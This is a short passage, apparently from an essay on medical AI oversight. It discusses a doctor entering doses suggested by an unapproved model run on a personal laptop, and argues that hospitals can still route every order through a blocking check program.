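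The hardest case is a doctor who runs a downloaded model on a personal laptop and types the dose it suggests into the patient's record. The model has no supplier to sue and no approved use, and it may leave no log. The hospital may never learn that the doctor used it. But the hospital can still make sure that every order goes through the blocking program, whether a person or a model proposed the dose.
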